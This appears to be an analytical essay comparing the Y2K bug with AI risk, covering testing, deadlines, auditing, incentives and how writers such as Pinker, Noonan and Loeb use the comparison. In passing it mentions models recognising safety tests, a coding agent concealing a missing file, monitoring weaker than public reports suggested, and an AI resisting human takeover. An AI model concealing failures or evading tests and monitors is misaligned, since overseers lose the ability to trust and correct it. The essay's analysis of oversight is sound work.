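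Even a model that could not recognise tests would be harder to check than a 1990s payroll system. Thomas says that testing never finds most software errors, so passing a Y2K test did not prove that a system was safe. But Y2K testers knew which condition to simulate, because they knew what the date would be. AI testers have to guess which of a vast number of situations might make a model do something harmful. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods in use would reveal a higher risk.

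The lack of an equivalent test for AI weakens Koppel's hope more than any other difference, especially if the commenter was right that the clock test was decisive. It affects politics as well as engineering. A factory manager who doubted the consultants in 1998 could run the clock test, but a minister in 2026 has no similar way to check warnings about AI or a company's reassurances.

### A date nobody could move

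The Y2K deadline made people act, and it meant everyone would soon find out who had been right. In computer security, Thomas expects the risks from badly designed software to keep growing because "there is no deadline to compel urgent action". AI has no such deadline either. Nobody knows when a model will become capable enough for misalignment to be catastrophic, and people might not recognize that point even when it comes.

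Governments can set their own deadlines. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These dates may well speed things up, but politicians chose them and can postpone them, whereas no government could postpone 1 January 2000. They are also deadlines for companies to have auditors, not for their models to be safe. Companies must hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Y2K auditors, by contrast, had a British standard from the start of 1997, and clients and auditors increasingly cited it in their contracts and requirements.

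A fixed date also helped keep people honest. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that national Y2K coordinators nearly always predicted their own countries' results better than outsiders did. It thought this was because coordinators would have to answer for what happened in January, so they erred on the side of caution. The center was praising its own network, and some countries failed to report incidents. Even so, the incentive was real, since a coordinator who overpromised in November would be in trouble within weeks.

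An AI company that understates a risk may not be found out for years, if ever. METR's review gives a reason to worry about this. METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public only had to wait until midnight to learn how serious Y2K was, but what it learns about AI risks depends much more on what an outside reviewer can see and publish.

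### Who gains from the repair?

A company that repaired its date faults in 1999 protected its own payroll, deliveries and accounts. If it had left the faults alone, most of the harm would have fallen on the company itself, on a known day. It also usually had no reason to want a competitor's faults to remain, because the two might share suppliers.

AI companies have some of the same motives. Customers don't want a coding agent that conceals a missing file, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to fix that behavior. The motive is weaker for a rare failure that could harm the whole world, because the company would bear only a small part of the damage but most of the cost of delaying a model for further safety work, and its rivals could use the delay to get ahead. Governments racing to develop AI have much the same problem. That makes the international cooperation Koppel admires a weak precedent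 for the coordination problem he fears, since countries shared their Y2K repairs because none of them lost anything when another country's power stations kept running.

Visa is a better precedent than the United Nations here. It could get companies to act when they had too little reason of their own, because they needed something it controlled. To do the same with AI companies, someone would have to control something they need, such as permission to sell, access to computer chips or insurance. Asking them to cooperate would probably achieve as little as Visa's first deadline did.

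### What does carry over

Audit pressure carries over best because it works on directors, whatever kind of fault the auditors are looking for. Outside review of AI companies already leads to some changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review and a list of the differences. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes METR had assessed. But AI auditors can't yet ask for a certificate that a system has passed a good test, as Y2K auditors could. The risk is that companies will get auditors' signatures and the public will take them to mean more than they do.

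Shared tools helped a great deal with Y2K and could help with AI. The US government's audit office, the GAO, published guides to assessing systems in 1997, to testing and contingency planning in 1998, and to managing the day itself in 1999, so organisations did not have to invent their own methods. AI companies could likewise share tests and monitoring software, and smaller developers would benefit as the late starters did with Y2K. However, many organisations kept their Y2K databases private for legal, security or commercial reasons, which AI companies have too. Unlike a date test, a published AI test could also end up in the data used to train the next model, making the test easier for that model to recognise.

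The routine part of the Y2K work may be the easiest to copy. Firms listed their systems, found out what depended on what, and planned how to keep operating if something failed. An organisation that uses AI could likewise record where its models run, what they have access to and which jobs its staff could still do without them. The center's December 1999 forecast, as reported by E-Commerce Times, relied partly on repairs, but also on society's general resilience and on how few digital controls most infrastructure used. An organisation can keep some of that resilience before anyone solves alignment.

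Backups have to be chosen carefully. The center warned in 1999 that a spare controller was no help if it had the same design as the main one, because both would fail at the same moment. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to check another could have the same problem. Staff who can take over by hand, as they did in Venezuela, are a better safeguard against this kind of failure, though they would be less useful against an AI system that was trying to stop them.

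## How have others used Y2K in arguments about AI risk?

Koppel is unusual in giving Y2K a whole post. Y2K has been a minor example in years of argument about AI risk on LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Y2K comes up mostly in comments, often in a single sentence, and the commenters disagree about what it shows. Even Koppel's post drew only two substantive comments, plus some typo corrections.

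Y2K was also missing from at least one deliberate search for precedents. In 2013 the director of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked a researcher to develop an objection to MIRI's mission, that no one could know what to do about AI so far in advance. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), the post that introduced the project, lists eleven possible cases of people making a long-range prediction and acting on it, from an 1896 forecast of climate change to China's one-child policy. Y2K appears only in the comments. When the researcher asked how big the threat had been, the commenter who had suggested it offered competing cost estimates and admitted to leaning towards fixing things when they fail.

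Writers for a general readership have made more of Y2K, often as a reason to doubt warnings about AI.

### Y2K as a false alarm

*The existential threat from AI* (Haines, Huxley and Hyde, 2023) consists of separate letters responding to the Guardian's coverage of AI. Only Phyl Hyde mentioned Y2K. Hyde thought the fear of AI followed the same "playbook" as the Y2K panic, in which somebody exaggerates a future danger to companies and politicians, then charges them research and consultancy fees for the solution. Hyde would rather deal with the harms AI was already causing, which were easy to see and had fairly obvious remedies.

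Thomas admits that his trade did some of this, though it also found real faults. A seller's motive is a good reason to get a second opinion from someone who isn't selling anything, and there are such people in AI. Peggy Noonan's late 2023 newspaper column, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, describes Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent 30 years as a professor studying neural networks. He left Google that year and soon began warning of an "existential threat". He may be wrong, but he does not seem to have been selling anything.

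Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, gives a fuller version of the false-alarm argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and in a newspaper essay adapted from it. He uses Y2K to argue that scientists and technologists are as prone to end-of-the-world thinking as anyone else. Like Quiggin, he points to the countries and small businesses that did not prepare, which he says had no problems either. He compares the people who took credit for the repairs to a salesman of elephant repellent. Later he names annihilation by AI as one of the threats that strike him as "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug".

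Pinker gets the fault wrong. A simple check on a bank card's expiry date was enough to cause a failure, but he supposes that a program would have crashed because it divided something by the number of years since 1900, and complains that nobody explained why it would do that. He is also wrong that there were "no problems", since the Senate committee listed failures abroad.

*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, a post on LessWrong, also points out that Pinker leaves out an inconvenient part of his own source. He cites a short New York Times article about a documentary video on Y2K. According to the article, a lot was overblown, but "there were also legitimate concerns". The critique is less convincing about embedded chips. It objects that Pinker says very few machines had a fault that mattered, whereas the video says only that "most" of the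 chips needed no repair. The Senate committee's figures for embedded chips show that Pinker is closer to the truth.

Pinker also argues that false alarms can do great harm. He says that fear of an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that the mere possibility of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. Y2K fits this argument badly, because its main cost was money and some of the spending had lasting benefits. According to the article Pinker cites, lessons from the Y2K work helped the financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

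Pinker's reasons for dismissing the danger from AI are mostly separate from Y2K. He thinks people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which go together in humans but needn't in a designed machine. He also finds it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". That second reason has become less convincing, since developers do test their models and the models increasingly recognise the tests. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a response to the book on the EA Forum, adds that Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one, while the people he criticises worry that somebody will build one by accident.

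Pinker acknowledges that the Y2K panic "does not mean that all warnings of potential catastrophes are false alarms". Readers could easily miss this caveat in coverage of his essay such as *Harvard psychologist*, in Becker's Hospital Review, which had a headline calling AI fear-mongering "the Y2K of the 21st century".

### Y2K as a danger that people removed

The usual reply is that the problem was real and little went wrong because people fixed it. A LessWrong commenter made this point under a post about when individuals should prepare for disasters, which had treated Y2K as a case of early action followed by no disaster.

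The post's author accepted this but was asking a different question. In 1999 a household could not test whether the power company's repairs had worked, so some people stocked up early and others waited. After a quiet New Year, those who had waited learned that waiting was fine. They would have learned the same thing whether engineers had prevented a disaster or there had never been any danger. The author worries that this is bad training for a disaster that nobody prevents.

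Both have a point, because they have different decisions in mind. A government deciding whether to pay for repairs needs to know what repairs achieve, while a family deciding whether to store water needs to know how likely the repairs are to fail. Arguments about AI risk are mostly about what companies and governments should do, so the commenter's question matters more there.

Noonan applies the idea about bad training to a whole society. An acquaintance suggested to her that the 21st century had been "a reverse Y2K", in which computers caused no havoc at midnight but have caused it ever since through social media and its algorithms. On this view, few people tried to counter it because 2000 had turned out all right. She thinks people are now accepting AI just as passively.

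Noonan has no evidence for her appealing theory that Y2K is what made people passive. People had plenty of other reasons to embrace social media, and the quick reopening of the markets in 2001 suggests that at least some institutions came out of Y2K better prepared. She ends by urging readers to focus "as if this is Y2K, only real", but earlier in the column she says that remedies "may have saved the day", and if they did, the Y2K threat was real too.

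The argument that repairs prevented a Y2K disaster defends the people who warned about it, but it is less reassuring about AI. One EA Forum writer, reviewing earlier technology scares, rejected the comparison with AI both because of the repair work and because programmers knew how to repair dates, while experts have no agreed plan for making a superintelligent AI behave as intended. Someone who accepts both reasons can't use Y2K to dismiss the danger from AI or to assume that it will be averted too.

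### Y2K and the Rapture

Some people treated the date bug as a religious event. Pinker quotes the American preacher Jerry Falwell, who believed that Y2K might be "God's instrument to shake this nation" and start a revival before the Rapture, when believers expect Christ to take them up to heaven. In a LessWrong discussion of whether past prophets of doom had been right, one commenter put Y2K in the same class as the Rapture and put nuclear war in a different class. The commenter thought the real debate was which class AI belonged to.

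Grouping Y2K with the Rapture confuses the software fault with the people who believed in it. Falwell's beliefs had no effect on whether a payroll program could subtract 50 from 00. Someone else in the same discussion more usefully observed that the better Y2K predictions were specific enough to also serve as a guide to preventing the trouble. A forecast of the Rapture doesn't identify anything people could repair. By this standard, Y2K belongs with nuclear war, since people can trace how each would cause damage and where they might intervene. AI is harder to place because researchers can describe ways a model might cause harm and test for some of them, but nobody can give a date or a complete list.

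Koppel also joined this discussion. When another commenter brought up countries that had prepared little for Y2K, Koppel replied that, according to the consensus view, the investment others made had protected those countries. That overstates the agreement, given Quiggin's objections.

### Loeb on cheap standards and dependence

In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) accepts that the Y2K danger was real and that people removed it, calling it a challenge "successfully met." He says Y2K cannot show whether AI will end the world, and asks instead whether attention to such scenarios distracts people from duller dangers. He asks which of today's harmless-looking technical standards will cause trouble in thirty years, and how far people who refuse to use AI depend on it anyway because it runs in the background of services they need.

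His first question comes from the history of the two-digit year, a programmers' habit that standards bodies made official. A US government standard, which Loeb dates to 1968, set the date as six digits, with two for the year. In 1971, the American National Standards Institute issued a standard that allowed people to shorten a four-digit year when the century was implied. Both standards covered data exchange between systems, which made the habit harder for any one company to break.

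Both standards mentioned the relevant exception. The government standard said the year could be extended to four digits when the information covered more than one century. So the people who wrote the rules had thought of the problem, but they treated four digits as an option for unusual cases, which became normal after 1999.

In 1971, shortly after the standards came into effect, the computer scientist Robert Bemer published what Loeb describes as the first warning of Y2K. He wrote in a computer company's journal that "extreme caution should be exercised" with two-digit years. In 1979 he warned more explicitly that a program might "fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". Loeb says that others echoed him, but that the concern caught on only a few years before the deadline. Bemer's 1971 article would have met the first half of MIRI's test, since he saw the problem 29 years ahead, but would probably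 have failed the second half, because so few people acted on it.

This history is good evidence for Loeb's point that a saving which makes sense for each user can become expensive for everybody once they all depend on it. But the standards were not the only cause, because programmers were already using two digits in the 1960s. Loeb also does not name an AI standard that might turn out the same way. Bemer could identify the date format as a problem because anyone who thought about it could see when it would fail. Most bad standards have no predictable failure date, and people learn which ones are bad too late to act on it.

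Loeb's other question, about dependence, is based on what American officials learned from Y2K. When the House of Representatives held its first hearing on the bug in 1996, several witnesses called it an infrastructure issue. An assistant secretary of defense testified that the country had "become dependent on computers". In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, in which he recognised that automating and linking these systems was creating "new vulnerabilities". The Senate's special committee on Y2K held its first hearing on utilities and the power grid. These officials were mostly worried about machines that most people never saw and could not choose to do without, rather than home computers.

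Loeb thinks AI is moving into the same places, including banking, telecommunications, and oil and gas. He is probably right that this gets too little attention compared with extinction, though he offers no evidence that worrying about one makes people worry less about the other. The two risks also overlap more than he suggests. An AI system with dangerous aims could do far more damage if it already ran payments or power stations, so a record of where AI systems are used and how to work without them would help against both.

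### What one alarm can show about another

Koppel and Loeb agree that Y2K was a real problem but draw different lessons for AI. Pinker and Noonan both play Y2K down, but Pinker dismisses the danger from AI and Noonan is frightened of it. So settling what happened in 2000 would not settle the argument about AI. Everybody already knows that some warnings come true and others don't, so one more example of either kind adds very little.

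Whether Y2K counts as a false alarm has little effect on the estimated share of warnings that are false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone has fairly collected 20 past warnings of technological disaster and found that 15 (75%) were false. Adding Y2K as a false alarm makes the share 16 out of 21 (76%), while adding it as a true alarm makes it 15 out of 21 (71%). The difference is about five percentage points, and it would be smaller with a longer list.

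Nobody has such a list, and it would be hard to make because people remember the warnings that were spectacularly right or embarrassingly wrong. One commenter on the MIRI project argued that, for this reason, the ratio of successes to failures in its list was almost meaningless. The researcher thought "meaningless" was too strong and said that the project would not simply count cases. Y2K would also be hard to classify, because the warning about faulty software was true but the warning about the end of civilisation almost certainly wasn't. Successful repairs distort the record further by making true warnings look false.

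*A Detailed Critique* argues against Pinker that people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. They would find no past human extinction whether the risk had been tiny or considerable, so its absence is less reassuring than it seems.

People who fear AI make the same mistake in the other direction. They sometimes point out that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. This example is a good reason not to be certain that something is impossible, but it doesn't show whether today's sceptics are wrong about AI.

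A past alarm is more useful when it gives us something to check in the new case. Hyde's letter raises the question of who profits from the warning, and Loeb's essay raises the question of which systems would stop if the technology failed. Pinker's suggestion that people are prone to technological panic is harder to apply, because Y2K also shows that people can neglect a problem. Most senior managers were still not fully aware of the bug 24 years after Bemer's article, yet officials later worried even about microwave ovens. Anyone who wants to correct for human bias about AI first needs evidence about AI to work out whether people are now closer to neglect or panic.
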